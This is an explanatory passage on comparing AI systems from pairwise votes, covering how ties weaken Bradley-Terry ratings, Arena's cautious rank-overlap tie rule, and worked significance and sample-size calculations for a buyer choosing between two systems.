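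In their test on nine classifiers of toxic comments, 88% of comparisons were ties, because two classifiers usually gave the same yes-or-no answer. They conclude that Bradley-Terry does poorly with so many draws. The ranking still had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, but the gaps between ratings had almost disappeared. The most accurate classifiers were right 89.5% of the time and the least accurate 75.4%, yet the ratings gave the best only about a 58% chance of beating the worst. Gaps that small take many comparisons to measure reliably.

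### Choosing between two close systems

Arena uses the confidence intervals of its ratings to report a range of possible ranks for each chatbot, and treats two chatbots as tied if their ranges overlap. Such a tie reflects uncertainty in the ratings, not how often voters declared a draw between them.

The rule is very cautious. Suppose three systems have ratings of 1520, 1510 and 1500, each with a confidence interval of ±6. The first could rank first or second, and the third could rank second or third. Because both could rank second, the rule calls the first and third systems tied, even though their confidence intervals don't overlap and the first is clearly better. A buyer comparing two systems should look at the difference between their ratings and its uncertainty.

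Direct comparisons on the buyer's own questions are better evidence. Suppose that over 1,000 questions A wins 340, B wins 310 and 350 are draws. The usual test of whether the difference could be chance divides the lead by the square root of the number of decided votes:

$$\frac{340-310}{\sqrt{340+310}} \approx 1.2$$

A value of about 2 would be reasonable evidence that A is better. The formula does not include draws, so how they are counted does not affect which system is ahead.

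More votes might reveal a difference between the two systems. Lee's formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference is $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where $n$ is the number of decided votes and $\delta$ is the winner's share of them minus one half. Here $\delta$ is 0.023, so the comparison would need about 4,900 decided votes, or 7,600 votes including draws.

The draws do affect how much the buyer would gain by switching from B to A. A's net advantage is 3 questions in 100, with a 95% interval from −2 to +8. If the advantage must be at least 10 in 100 to justify the cost of switching, the buyer has enough evidence to stay with B. If 5 in 100 would be enough, the result is inconclusive.

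Since draws are more common on very easy questions, the buyer should also look at the harder questions separately, choosing them before seeing the votes. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are hard, and on these A wins 240, B wins 210 and 50 are draws. A's advantage there is 6 in 100, twice the overall figure, but the interval runs from about −2 to +14. If mistakes on hard questions are serious, the buyer has reason to collect more votes on those questions. Otherwise, the buyer can reasonably take the cheaper system.
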